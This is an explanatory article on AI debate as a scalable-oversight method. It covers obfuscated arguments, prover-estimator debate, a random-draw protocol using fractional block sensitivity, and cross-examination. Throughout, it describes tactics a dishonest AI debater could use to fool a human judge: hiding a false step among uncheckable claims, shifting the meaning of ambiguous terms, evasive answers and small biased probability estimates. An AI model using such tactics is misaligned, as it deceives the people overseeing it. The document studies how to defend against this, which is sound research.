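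### When the full argument is too long to write

An AI system may reach an answer in far fewer steps than a person would need to check it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about extending doubly-efficient debate, gives the example of a rule of thumb that a model has learned from its training data. The model can apply the rule quickly, but a full justification that a person could follow might be about as long as the training data. Doubly-efficient debate would require Alice to write out that entire justification.

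If the extended Church–Turing thesis is right, the version a person can check should be only polynomially longer than the AI system's own calculation. That increase can still be large. If the length is squared, a million steps become a trillion.

The natural way to save work is to expand only the step in dispute. Suppose Alice reaches her answer in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full explanation would have a million steps. If Alice lists her own 1,000 steps and explains only the one Bob questions, she writes about 2,000.

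But this shortcut depends on Bob knowing which step to question. Alice can fill her list with claims that neither debater can settle, one of which is false. Bob may then have to expand all 1,000 to find the false one, which again takes a million steps. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments because it never relies on this shortcut. The honest debater's work therefore grows with the whole argument, even though the judge's does not.

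Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this a significant sacrifice. Their example is one AI system that writes software and another that reviews it. In a debate that expands only the disputed points, the programmer can wait for the reviewer's questions, but under the doubly-efficient rules it has to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

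### Accepting a proof without an example

The birthday case suggests changing the rule for "some" to let a defender give a general proof instead of a witness. Alice could then win by pointing out that there are 367 people and only 366 dates.

However, requiring a witness also protects the judge. If no test would have caught the billing fault, a liar who claims that one would have cannot name one that works, and Bob can win by asking for it. If the rules accept a general proof, the liar can instead argue over several hundred steps that, with so many tests, one was bound to catch the fault, and Bob has to find the bad step. Even experts can miss one, and Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

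Accepting a proof therefore makes most sense when Bob can check all of it, as he can with the birthday argument. For longer proofs, the rules could require Alice to write out every step, as in doubly-efficient debate, which would limit her to proofs that both debaters have the resources to go through.

### Letting the challenger say "there is a flaw somewhere"

The rules could also let Bob object to an argument as a whole, without naming a faulty step. This would be an honest answer to the claims about RSA-2048. But a dishonest Bob could make the same objection to any long argument, including a sound one. If the judge accepts such objections, Bob can defeat any long argument, and if the judge ignores them, Alice can win with an obfuscated one.

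Spot checks rarely reveal whether a long argument contains a flaw. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. A judge who checks 100 at random will miss the bad step nine times out of ten, and will then have no way to distinguish the argument from a sound one. The judge would have to check 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding the error. Sampling works much better when a conclusion can be false only if many of its sub-claims are false, and Li and colleagues build their rules around arguments of this kind.

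A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the other side's argument is of the suspicious kind. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would always work. A physicist may recognise a messy approach from having solved many problems, but have no explanation that would persuade a judge. A liar could also start the same debate by calling an honest argument suspicious.

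Bob might also test whether Alice could know what she claims to know. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how this might work for factoring. Bob multiplies two primes of his choosing and gives the product to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. He asks the copy the kind of question that Alice claims to have answered, such as whether the number has a factor in a certain range. If the copy answers, Bob may move the debate to this new problem, where he knows the correct answer and can win if the copy is wrong.

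As a reader of the post objected, the copy can avoid this trap by saying that it doesn't know, and Bob then has to return to Alice's original argument. The reply was that repeated answers of "I don't know" to similar problems should count as evidence against Alice, but that nobody had worked out how to define "similar" usefully. Without a good definition, a dishonest Bob could set harder problems than those in an honest Alice's argument and use her copy's failure to discredit her.

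The method also fails on some problems because Bob cannot make a version with a known answer. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns an input into an output that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a puzzle asks for an input that gives a particular output. Bob can make one he knows how to solve if he is free to pick an input first and calculate the output from it. But if the output is fixed in advance, he cannot find a matching input any more easily than Alice can.

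### Sharing the burden

The rules could require both debaters to say how confident they are in each claim, instead of making Bob find the flaw alone. Barnes and Christiano had already tried this. They scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, because simply rewarding the better answer would favour overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a liar who puts it at 99.99% will look better than an honest debater 98% of the time.

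Probabilities also let Bob claim that A and B cannot both be true without guessing which is false. He can say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance of being true if A is. But if the flaw lies in one of 1,000 steps, the debate may end at a step that Alice calls certain and Bob calls 99.9% likely. Few judges could reliably tell which of them is closer to the truth, so a liar would still have a good chance of going undetected.

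Prover-estimator debate moves more of the burden to Alice, who has to pick one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw in her argument, she cannot reliably correct any of his estimates and Bob wins, so she gains nothing by making such an argument.

A dishonest Bob can use this rule against a true claim. If Alice's conclusion depends on a hundred sub-claims all being true, he can cast a little doubt on each of them. Each estimate looks reasonable, but together they make her conclusion seem unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are this sensitive to small changes in the estimates. To win, an honest Alice has to find a less sensitive argument for the same answer, which may not exist.

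## Claims that rest on many uncertain sub-claims

Under the connective rule for "and", Bob has to find the one false sub-claim in a long list. But people accept many conclusions without needing every piece of evidence to be correct. A medical review may back a treatment because most of the good trials support it, even if a few don't. Two recent debate protocols let sub-claims support a conclusion in looser ways like this, and neither requires Bob to identify the false sub-claim.

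### Estimating instead of choosing

Prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, lets Alice choose where the debate goes next. Each round has three steps (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025, *Prover-Estimator Debate*).

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The next round is about that sub-claim.

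After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on the last sub-claim. Alice gains points if Bob's probability for it was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction. Earlier rounds test whether Bob's probabilities for the new sub-claims are consistent with the probability he gave the claim they came from.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 sub-claims that must all be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the conclusion is false. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is nearly right and she gains almost nothing. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one in 10,000.

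If all 100 sub-claims are true, a dishonest Bob can still give these estimates, each only one percentage point off. The stability condition excludes decompositions that let such small errors overturn a true conclusion. A decomposition is ρ-stable if small errors in Bob's estimates can grow by at most a factor of ρ. So if each estimate is within one percentage point of the truth, the implied probability of the conclusion must be within ρ percentage points. A list of 100 necessary sub-claims has a ρ of 100.

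Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this definition in July 2026, after finding an error in their main theorem. The 2025 definition limited errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to earlier ones. In the example, anyone who accepts Bob's story and learns that the first 99 sub-claims are true must conclude that the hundredth is false. Bob's conditional estimate for the hundredth is therefore completely wrong, although his estimate for it alone is off by only one percentage point. The old definition counted this as a large error, so it did not guard against the attack. The corrected definition applies to each estimate on its own.

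### What the estimator's guarantee requires

If Alice is honest, has a stable decomposition and knows the answers to all the sub-claims, she is guaranteed a minimum reward whatever Bob does. Suppose ρ is 4 and Bob assigns a true claim a probability of zero. To stay consistent, he must be off by at least 25 percentage points on some sub-claim. Alice picks the one where he is furthest off. He can reduce his error to about 6 points in the next round and to under 2 in the round after. But the stakes quadruple each round, so he loses more from the small error left at the end than he gained from the first lie.

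If Alice lies, the guarantee is weaker. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy she uses, some Bob could give estimates that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. They construct this Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself and adjusting his estimates wherever she could exploit them. Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and gives an upper bound on the computation he needs. That amount grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, so each round must have few of them.

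The result also depends on Alice and Bob knowing the same things. A reader of the 2025 post asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that both debaters should have access to the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would, and that the result would not hold if Alice were a much stronger model.

When these conditions hold, honest answers earn the highest reward at equilibrium. If Alice lacks the answers on at most 1% of questions, and lacks a stable decomposition on at most another 1%, then near equilibrium she answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly. Designers could also detect failed training, because her average reward would fall below a known level.

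Guan and Hou trained small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on this protocol, and the models never came close to equilibrium. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In one sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they came from, and nearly all the estimator's probabilities were close to 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training rewards in practice, but models this weak could have failed under almost any rules. The debates were also too short to test whether the protocol exposes hidden flaws.

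### Drawing a sub-claim at random

Li, Xun and Chen, three of the researchers who corrected the stability condition, published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in October 2026. The players agree in advance on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit to how sensitive an argument may be. Each round then works as follows.

1. Alice breaks the current claim into sub-claims and labels each one true or false. She loses at once if the labels do not lead to her answer under the agreed rule.
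2. Bob calculates how easily a few wrong labels could overturn her conclusion. If the result is over the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. In the next round, Alice has to defend the label she gave it.

The judge rules on whichever sub-claim the debate reaches at the end.

Li and colleagues give the example of an AI system that has to defend a statistical assumption in a social science paper it has written. The players agree that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice labels 66 of them as sound and supportive. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers are sound and supportive, so at least 17 of her 66 labels are false. Bob then has a better than one in four chance of picking a false label if he chooses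 one of the 66 at random, even if he has read none of the papers.

He never needs to draw from the other 33, because Alice has already conceded them and a mistake there could only mean that she has more support than she claimed. So an honest Alice can admit that a third of the literature is against her without having to defend those papers.

The protocols differ in who picks the next sub-claim and in what that player has to know.

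| Rules | Who picks the next sub-claim | What the player needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Connective rule for "and" | Challenger | Which sub-claim is false |
| Prover-estimator debate | Prover | Which of the estimator's probabilities is wrong |
| October 2026 protocol | Challenger, by a random draw | How the conclusion depends on the sub-claims |

Because Bob draws at random, he can catch Alice even if she knows where the flaw is and he doesn't. Prover-estimator debate can't guarantee this.

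### Fractional block sensitivity

The measure Bob calculates is called fractional block sensitivity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when this measure is at most ρ. Its definition uses sets of labels that would overturn the conclusion if every label in the set were reversed. With 66 of 99 papers labelled true, any 17 of those 66 labels form such a set.

Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight, tᵢ, which will determine how often he draws it. Every overturning set must have a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the weights as small as he can:

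ρ = the smallest possible Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights in each overturning set add up to at least 1

This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that involves minimising or maximising a sum subject to limits on other sums. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so that the weights of any 17 add up to 1. The total is 66/17, or just under 4. As the number of papers grows, the ρ of a two-thirds majority approaches 4.

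The same number comes from looking at the problem from a liar's side. She gives a weight, w, to each overturning set B:

ρ = the largest possible Σ w(B), where every w(B) ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim, the weights of the sets containing it add up to at most 1

If she picks a set B with probability w(B)/ρ and makes the labels in it false, each label is false with probability at most 1/ρ, and no other choice of probabilities gives a smaller maximum. The two linear programs have the same optimal value by strong duality, so his best way of looking for a lie does as well as her best way of hiding one allows.

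The weights can differ between sub-claims. Suppose Alice says a bridge is ready to open because an inspector approved it and either a load test or a computer model showed that it was strong enough. She labels all three sub-claims true. Her conclusion is false if the inspector did not approve the bridge, or if neither the test nor the model showed that it was strong enough. Bob gives the inspection a weight of 1 and splits another 1 between the test and the model, so ρ is 2. He asks about the inspection half the time and about the test or the model the other half. If the conclusion is false, he has at least an even chance of drawing a false label.

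The "and" and the "or" in this example affect ρ very differently. For a claim that n things are all true, ρ is n, because one wrong label is enough to make the claim false. For a claim that at least one of n things is true, ρ is 1. If that claim is false, every part that Alice labelled true must be false, so any one of them shows that she is wrong. The connective rules also favour a player defending "or", who can pick which half to support. But those rules let Alice pick after Bob's challenge, whereas here she has to label every part beforehand. If she is sure of the load test and unsure of the model, she should label the model false so that Bob will not ask about it.

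### The chance of catching a lie

Suppose Alice's main claim is false. If all her labels were correct, the agreed rule would give the correct answer, so some of them must be wrong. The wrong labels form an overturning set, because correcting them would change her conclusion. Bob's weights for that set add up to at least 1, and all his weights add up to at most ρ, so he draws a wrong label with probability at least 1/ρ.

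Alice then has to defend that wrong label, which puts her in the same position as at the start. For this to continue for d rounds, Bob must draw a wrong label d times in a row, which happens with probability at least (1/ρ)ᵈ. If he does, the judge rules on a false claim and Alice loses.

The table shows the effect on three kinds of argument, each with three rounds and 99 sub-claims per round. The last column gives the number of debates needed for a 99% chance of catching a lie at least once.

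| What Alice claims in each round | ρ | Guaranteed chance in one debate | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most are true, and she labels 66 true | About 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| Most are true, and she labels 50 true | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 576,000 |
| All 99 are true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 4.5 million |

All three arguments have the same 970,299 claims at the bottom. A few hundred random debates can replace checking them all for the two-thirds majority, but for the conjunction it would be quicker to check every claim once than to run the debates. A bare majority is nearly as bad, because a single false label among the 50 would overturn it.

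The theory treats the judge's answers as correct by definition, so an honest Alice wins every one of these debates, and a single loss proves that she lied. If the judge were wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates. Designers could look at how often she loses instead, but a liar whom Bob catches in one debate out of 64 loses only slightly more often than an honest debater who loses one in 100 because the judge errs. The majority vote makes the conclusion robust against a few wrong sub-claims, but each debate still ends with a ruling on a single sub-claim.

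### True claims without a robust argument

To pass the sensitivity check, an honest debater needs more than a true claim. Li and colleagues prove that she can always win if, at every stage, she can find a decomposition within the limit and label all its sub-claims correctly. In three rounds with 99 sub-claims each, she has to give 297 correct labels. If she wrongly labels one of the 66 papers as supportive, her conclusion may still be true, but Bob will make her defend the mistake in one of every 66 draws on average.

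If Alice's only argument is a long chain of necessary steps, she may have no way to win. Suppose the limit is four parts per round and the debate has three rounds. She can divide 64 steps into four groups of 16, divide one of those into four groups of four, and then list the four steps in one of those. A 65th step would not fit, so she would lose with a correct argument of 65 steps. Raising the limit to five would make room for 125 steps but lower the guaranteed chance of catching a lie from 1 in 64 to 1 in 125.

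Short chains of reasoning can therefore pass the rule, because the corrected stability condition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ in each round. Barnes, commenting on the 2025 post, concluded that arguments in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step, were "out". She was discussing the original condition, which she understood to require the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error among its parts.

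Li and colleagues argue that the rule is natural for claims that depend on fuzzy human judgement. Simple arithmetic supports them. If an argument needs 99 independent judgements to be right, and each has a 99% chance of being right, the whole set has only a 37% chance. But if 66 of 99 papers seem to support a conclusion, and each judgement has only a 90% chance of being right, then most of the papers almost certainly do support it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the rule to a common practice in scientific reviews that combine many studies, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

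A majority can also be wrong in a way that the sensitivity check does not reveal. If 66 papers all use the same faulty data, they may seem to support a claim strongly and still all be wrong. Bob's draw would catch this only if the sub-claims include the soundness of the papers and the judge can recognise the fault. Otherwise the problem lies in the agreed rule, which counts a claim as true if most papers support it. The protocol requires a rule that people can easily verify, and lets the judge's side reject decompositions that are hard to verify, even correct ones. An honest debater with an unusual but sound argument could lose at this stage too.

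It is an open question how often true claims have robust arguments. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the 2019 trials might have used poor tactics and might have been able to rely more on independent lines of evidence. But she also mentioned Christiano's counterexample of an AI system that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. The system may know what a sentence means but have no short, robust argument for it. In reply, Jacob Pfau suggested testing debaters on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can read the proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could offer another correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

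### Testing the rule on a mathematical proof

The defence from fuzzy judgement is much weaker for a mathematical proof. Reversing any step of a correct 1,000-step proof would break it, but mathematicians regard this as normal and not as a sign of weakness. If each step either follows or does not, and this can be checked reliably, doubts do not build up along the chain.

Alice could not use this proof in three rounds with a limit of 4. She might have to argue instead that the theorem holds in most tested cases, or that most experts believe it. These arguments would pass the sensitivity check more easily but would be worse reasons to believe the theorem. She may not have them either if the theorem is new.

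Adding evidence for each step does not solve the problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in 2025 that enough independent evidence for each human judgement would make an argument stable under the original definition. Suppose Alice supports each of 99 necessary steps with five pieces of evidence, decided by majority vote. Three of the five votes would have to change to overturn a step, so each step has a ρ of 5/3. The conclusion needs all 99 steps, so the whole argument has a ρ of 99 times 5/3, or 165. The extra evidence makes an accidental error less likely, but it gives a dishonest debater more places to hide a deliberate one.

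The rule makes more sense for informal proofs, where a person has to judge whether each step is convincing and may miss an error. If a program can check every step, there is little reason to debate sensitivity. Doubly-efficient debate is also a better fit when Alice can write out the whole proof. Li and colleagues note that the same method would work for their own decompositions, but they consider it infeasible in most cases because the debaters would have to go through the entire tree.

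The random draw also wastes some of what Bob knows. Barnes points out that debaters with the right mathematical concepts can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma, an intermediate result in a proof, is correct. Such a Bob can go straight to the bad step in a flawed proof, as the rule for "and" would let him. Under the sensitivity rule, Alice loses with a long proof even when both debaters could easily have found any mistake in it. Barnes hopes for a protocol that could distinguish these proofs from arguments whose flaws neither debater can find. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

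### The limits of a black-box judge

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol with a black-box judge and the same decompositions can do much better than theirs. Their proof combines the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker, which makes the checker's task easier. The checker can see every sub-claim in the tree and communicate with Alice without limit, but it can get only m answers about the claims at the bottom.

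If a checker asks about ten claims in a conjunction of 99, some claim has at most a 10 in 99 chance of being asked about. If that claim is false and the rest are true, the checker gets the same answers as it would if all 99 were true, unless it asks about the false one. The general proof uses the liar's linear program to find an overturning set that the checker is unlikely to hit. If every stage has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then m questions change the checker's chance of accepting the claim by at most m/ρᵈ.

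To be right at least 95% of the time, a checker therefore needs at least 0.9ρᵈ answers. With three rounds, this is 58 answers for the two-thirds majority and about 873,000 for the conjunction. The total includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so the result is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge answers only one question but Bob has to examine every step.

The proof assumes that all the claims at the bottom are different questions. If 99 sub-claims all depended only on whether one data set was sound, a single answer would settle them. The proof also assumes that the judge is a black box, so the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. But a person who accepts one step of long division will probably accept another step of the same kind. The lower bound doesn't apply to a protocol that can use such patterns in the judge's answers.

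*How to Avoid Debate* shows how much a pattern can help when a single AI system has to prove its answer. Earlier work had shown that such proofs cannot be efficient for every task that depends on a black-box oracle, for much the same reason that a long conjunction is hard to check. The paper avoids this limit for two kinds of task.

In one, the conclusion stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers change. This is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, so it still excludes long chains. In the other, the conclusion may depend on every answer, but the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple mathematical pattern such as a straight line. Two different lines cross at most once, so a false claim about a line is wrong almost everywhere, and one check at a random point will probably expose it. With such an oracle, the verifier needs to ask only one question,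 provided the AI system lacks the computing power to break the cryptography involved.

A designer can convert a database into such a polynomial because its contents are already on record. Human judgement is harder to convert because the method needs answers at points that represent neither "true" nor "false", and a person who can say whether a proof step follows has no answer to give at those points. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt such methods to human judgement, since this would essentially require reading the code that produces it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge would be enough.

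## Claims whose logical form is in dispute

Players can apply the rules for connectives and for combining sub-claims only after they agree on how a claim divides into parts. Ordinary sentences can often be divided in more than one way. Suppose Alice says, "Some test catches every reported fault." She may mean that a single test catches them all, or that each fault has some test that catches it. If the sign-in test catches only the login fault, the invoice test catches only the billing fault, and there are no other tests or faults, her sentence is false on the first reading and true on the second.

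Which player chooses first also depends on the reading. On the first reading, Alice has to name a test, and Bob then names a fault that it misses. On the second, Bob has to name a fault, and Alice can then pick a test that catches it. If the judge adopts the first reading when Alice meant the second, Alice has to defend a false claim that she didn't mean to make.

The same thing can happen with "and", "or" and "not".

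| Sentence | Reading that lets the challenger choose first | Reading that lets the defender choose first |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket is valid on the train or the bus | It is valid on both | It is valid on at least one of them |
| All the tests did not pass | Every test failed | At least one test failed |
| The team fixed the lock and the alarm or the camera | The team fixed the lock, and also one of the other two | The team fixed both the lock and the alarm, or else the camera |

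Formal dialogues avoid this problem because the players state formulas, whose brackets and symbol order show their structure. In a debate, someone first has to work out the structure of an English sentence, and the debaters may disagree about it.

### A word with two meanings

A sentence can also have a clear structure but contain an unclear term. Barnes and colleagues describe how a liar can use such a term to argue for a false conclusion, Y. The liar claims that X is true and that X implies Y. Each claim is true on some reading of the term, but no single reading makes both true. The liar can choose a reading after hearing which claim the honest debater wants to challenge. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

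They ran into the problem in a debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean either the ice alone or the ice together with the air.

Suppose, for example, that the ice weighs 900 kilograms, so it must push aside 900 litres of water to float. At first, 100 litres of the space below the waterline is air. Once the air escapes and water fills the gap, the ice sinks until 900 litres of ice are below the waterline.

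| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | Does it increase? | Would an increase raise the water level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | 800 litres | 900 litres | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air | 900 litres | 900 litres | No | Yes |

The water level stays the same. But the liar can say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone if the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, or the ice and the air if the honest debater denies that the water would spill over.

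Lorenzen's rule for "if" would make matters worse. To challenge "If the iceberg's displacement increases, the water spills over", the honest debater would have to state that the displacement increases. This is true if it refers to the ice alone. But the liar could dispute it as a statement about the ice and the air, and the honest debater would then have to defend a false claim.

The honest debater can try to explain the trick to the judge. Barnes and colleagues give a sample explanation in which the debater points out that the liar first needed the total displacement to increase and later defended only an increase for the ice. It takes up about 220 of the 250 characters the trials allowed for an argument. Explanations like this sometimes worked, but not reliably. Displacement is a fairly simple idea, and the researchers expected more trouble with concepts less familiar to judges.

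### Why a penalty for ambiguity would hurt honest debaters

If a judge ruled against anyone who said something ambiguous, a liar could beat an honest debater by pointing out an ambiguity. Honest debaters also say ambiguous things, especially when they have to explain an unfamiliar idea in a few words. For example, an honest debater might say that a floating iceberg displaces its own weight in water. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the force with which the iceberg presses down, and these differ slightly because the surrounding air also holds the iceberg up a little.

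Breaking an argument into small claims adds to the problem, because each claim loses some of the context that made its meaning clear. For example, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice or the whole object, and to the volume below the waterline or the effect of the weight. It could even include displaced air as well as water.

The honest debater can ask which meaning the liar intends. This is enough when there are only two meanings and one question separates them. But if an exact definition would take more text than the judge can read, some ambiguity will remain after every clarification, and the liar can exploit what remains.

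Barnes and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the problem. A computer runs for an enormous number of steps, and a full description of its memory at any one moment would be longer than the whole debate. The liar makes a false claim about the result and summarises the memory at the start, middle and end of the run. At least one of the two halves must contain an error, and the honest debater has to say which.

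After a couple of rounds, all three descriptions are summaries, and a huge number of memory states may fit the middle summary. Some may follow correctly from a state that fits the first summary, and others may lead correctly to a state that fits the last, even if none does both. The liar can therefore defend either half, and the honest debater can't find out which half to challenge by asking a manageable number of questions.

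### Questioning an earlier copy

Under the rules of the 2019 trials, cross-examination makes the dishonest debater commit to one meaning before learning which half of the argument the honest debater will challenge.

1. A debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was immediately after writing that text.
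3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The debater may repeat the question to fresh copies, perhaps ten times, and choose one answer to show the judge.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchange the debater quotes. Because the copies cannot communicate with each other or see the later debate, the liar cannot adjust the copies' answers to suit the half under challenge.

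In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air below the waterline, or only the ice. If the copies usually say only the ice, the honest debater quotes that answer and argues that the water need not spill over. If they usually say both, the honest debater argues that the claim about the displacement is wrong because the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If they refuse to answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question to meet their objections and then show the judge any further refusal.

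An example about prime numbers shows the same method with less physics. The liar says that there are nine primes up to 20, although there are eight. The debate moves to the liar's claim that five of these are no greater than 10. The liar supports this by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

The honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The copy answers "greater than 5 and at most 10". The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater challenges the claim that it contains two. If the copy had included 5, the range would have contained two primes, but the liar would have counted 5 twice. The honest debater would then have challenged the step from the two smaller counts to the total of five.

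Which part is false depends on what "between" means, and the honest debater learns the meaning through cross-examination before having to choose a part to challenge.

Repeated questions also make random answers risky. If each copy were equally likely to include or exclude 5, ten copies would all agree only about once in 500 attempts. In nearly every other case, the honest debater could show the judge two contradictory answers.

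But repetition can also hurt an honest debater. If its copies misunderstand a question 5% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one wrong answer about 40% of the time. The opponent may then show the judge that answer and leave out the correct ones. An honest debater would need a chance to show how its other copies had answered.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle a larger class of problems, NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). These are yes-or-no problems where a correct "yes" has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. The proof itself may be exponentially long. For example, as the question grows from 20 to 40 characters, the proof might grow from about a million steps to about a trillion. NEXP contains every problem in PSPACE, and computer scientists believe it contains others too.

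Suppose a liar says that a proof with a trillion steps supports its answer. The proof is too long to write down, but 40 bits are enough to identify any one step. The honest debater can ask copies of the liar, taken from the start of the debate, what the proof contains at particular steps. If the copies answer consistently, the liar has in effect committed itself to a complete proof.

The honest debater can then steer the debate to a wrong step, where the judge has to check only a few symbols. If the liar changes a symbol to make the step look correct, the honest debater quotes the copies' different answer. The honest debater knows in advance what the copies will say, because the theory assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows.

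The catalogue entry *Class Description* notes that NEXP equals MIP, the class of problems that a fast verifier can settle by questioning several provers who cannot talk to one another. In MIP, the provers may have agreed beforehand to deceive the verifier, whereas the result for debate assumes that the debaters oppose each other and play perfectly. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* treats results of this kind as lower bounds, so debate with cross-examination might be able to settle even harder problems.

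Like the PSPACE theorem, this result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that obfuscated arguments remain a problem even with cross-examination. Copies of a dishonest debater can explain exactly what every sub-claim means without helping anyone find the false one.

A reader of the 2019 results also questioned whether two copies of a model would have the same knowledge, since each might use its computation on its own side of the argument. One of the researchers replied that the debaters could share intermediate calculations as well as training, but that the details were uncertain.

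Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used "cross-examination" more narrowly, for rules under which one debater carries out a calculation and the other picks one step for checking. Those rules can locate a wrong step in a calculation whose meaning is already clear. The 2019 version was also meant to establish what the debaters' words mean.

### Evasive answers and unstable play

The commitment depends on how the copy answers. Asked whether a claim is true, it may say that the question is badly framed and that neither "true" nor "false" would be quite right. Barnes and colleagues replied that a liar who says this should no longer be able to rely on the claim, because the honest debater can quote the answer, but they still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination.

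Even an honest debater sometimes has to refuse a question. If Bob asks, "Has the team stopped ignoring fault reports?" and the team never ignored any, both "yes" and "no" would be misleading. The judge has to distinguish this refusal from a liar's, but may not know the subject well enough to tell which questions make sense.

The researchers also designed, but had not tested, a version for human debaters with two teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room. If a debater suspects the opponent of changing the meaning of an earlier statement, the opponent's partner reads the debate only up to that statement and answers the same question. The suspicious debater's partner then reads both answers, and their team wins the debate if the partner correctly guesses which one came from the opponent's partner.

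Readers of the proposal noticed that a blind guess is right half the time. A debater who expects to lose can therefore improve its chances by making the accusation, even against an honest opponent.

Barnes and colleagues were also concerned that the game might have no equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own. A debater does better if its copies agree with one another, but it also does better if its opponent, which may be another copy of the same model, can't predict what it will do. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two.

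Suppose two teams of two play rock-paper-scissors. Teammates cannot communicate, and a team loses if its members make different choices while the other team's members match. A team that always plays rock will lose to one that always plays paper. In the ordinary game, the solution is to choose at random, but two teammates who each do this will match only one time in three. Every strategy therefore has a better reply, so neither team has a reason to keep the same one. Training on a game like this could keep shifting between strategies and never reach the one that the theory describes.

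### True statements in a misleading frame

A debater can choose which sentences to use, even when every sentence has a clear meaning. In the early trials, dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and made individually true claims that suggested a false answer. Honest debaters did worse when they had to spend their time attacking the other side's framework. Under the later rules, both sides therefore presented their own arguments at the same time, and each could object to the structure of the other's argument as well as to particular claims.

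*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that some of this freedom remains even when the verdict is correct. In its model, a debater biases each probability it reports by too little to risk losing. These small biases can reveal information about a matter the judge was never asked to decide, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes checking for errors that persist over several rounds, since each may be too small to dispute alone. This reduces the bias a debater can get away with, but does not prevent it from choosing among accurate ways of putting a point.

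### Checking that a statement is well formed

Standard dialogical logic assumes that the thesis is well formed, meaning that its parts fit together according to the rules of the language. Players can check this only outside the game. *Immanent Reasoning or Equality in Action* (Rahman, Mc Conaughey and colleagues, 2015) makes the check part of the game, in an exchange called a formation dialogue. Before asking for reasons, the opponent may ask the proponent to show that the thesis is a proposition, something that a player can meaningfully state and defend.

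In a formation dialogue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the challenger picks which part of a statement to examine, even when the statement is an "or". In the ordinary game, someone defending "Bali is warm or Bali is between" could pick the first half and never have to explain the second. In a formation dialogue, the challenger can ask about the second half, and the defender has to show that it is a proposition, because the whole statement makes sense only if both halves do.

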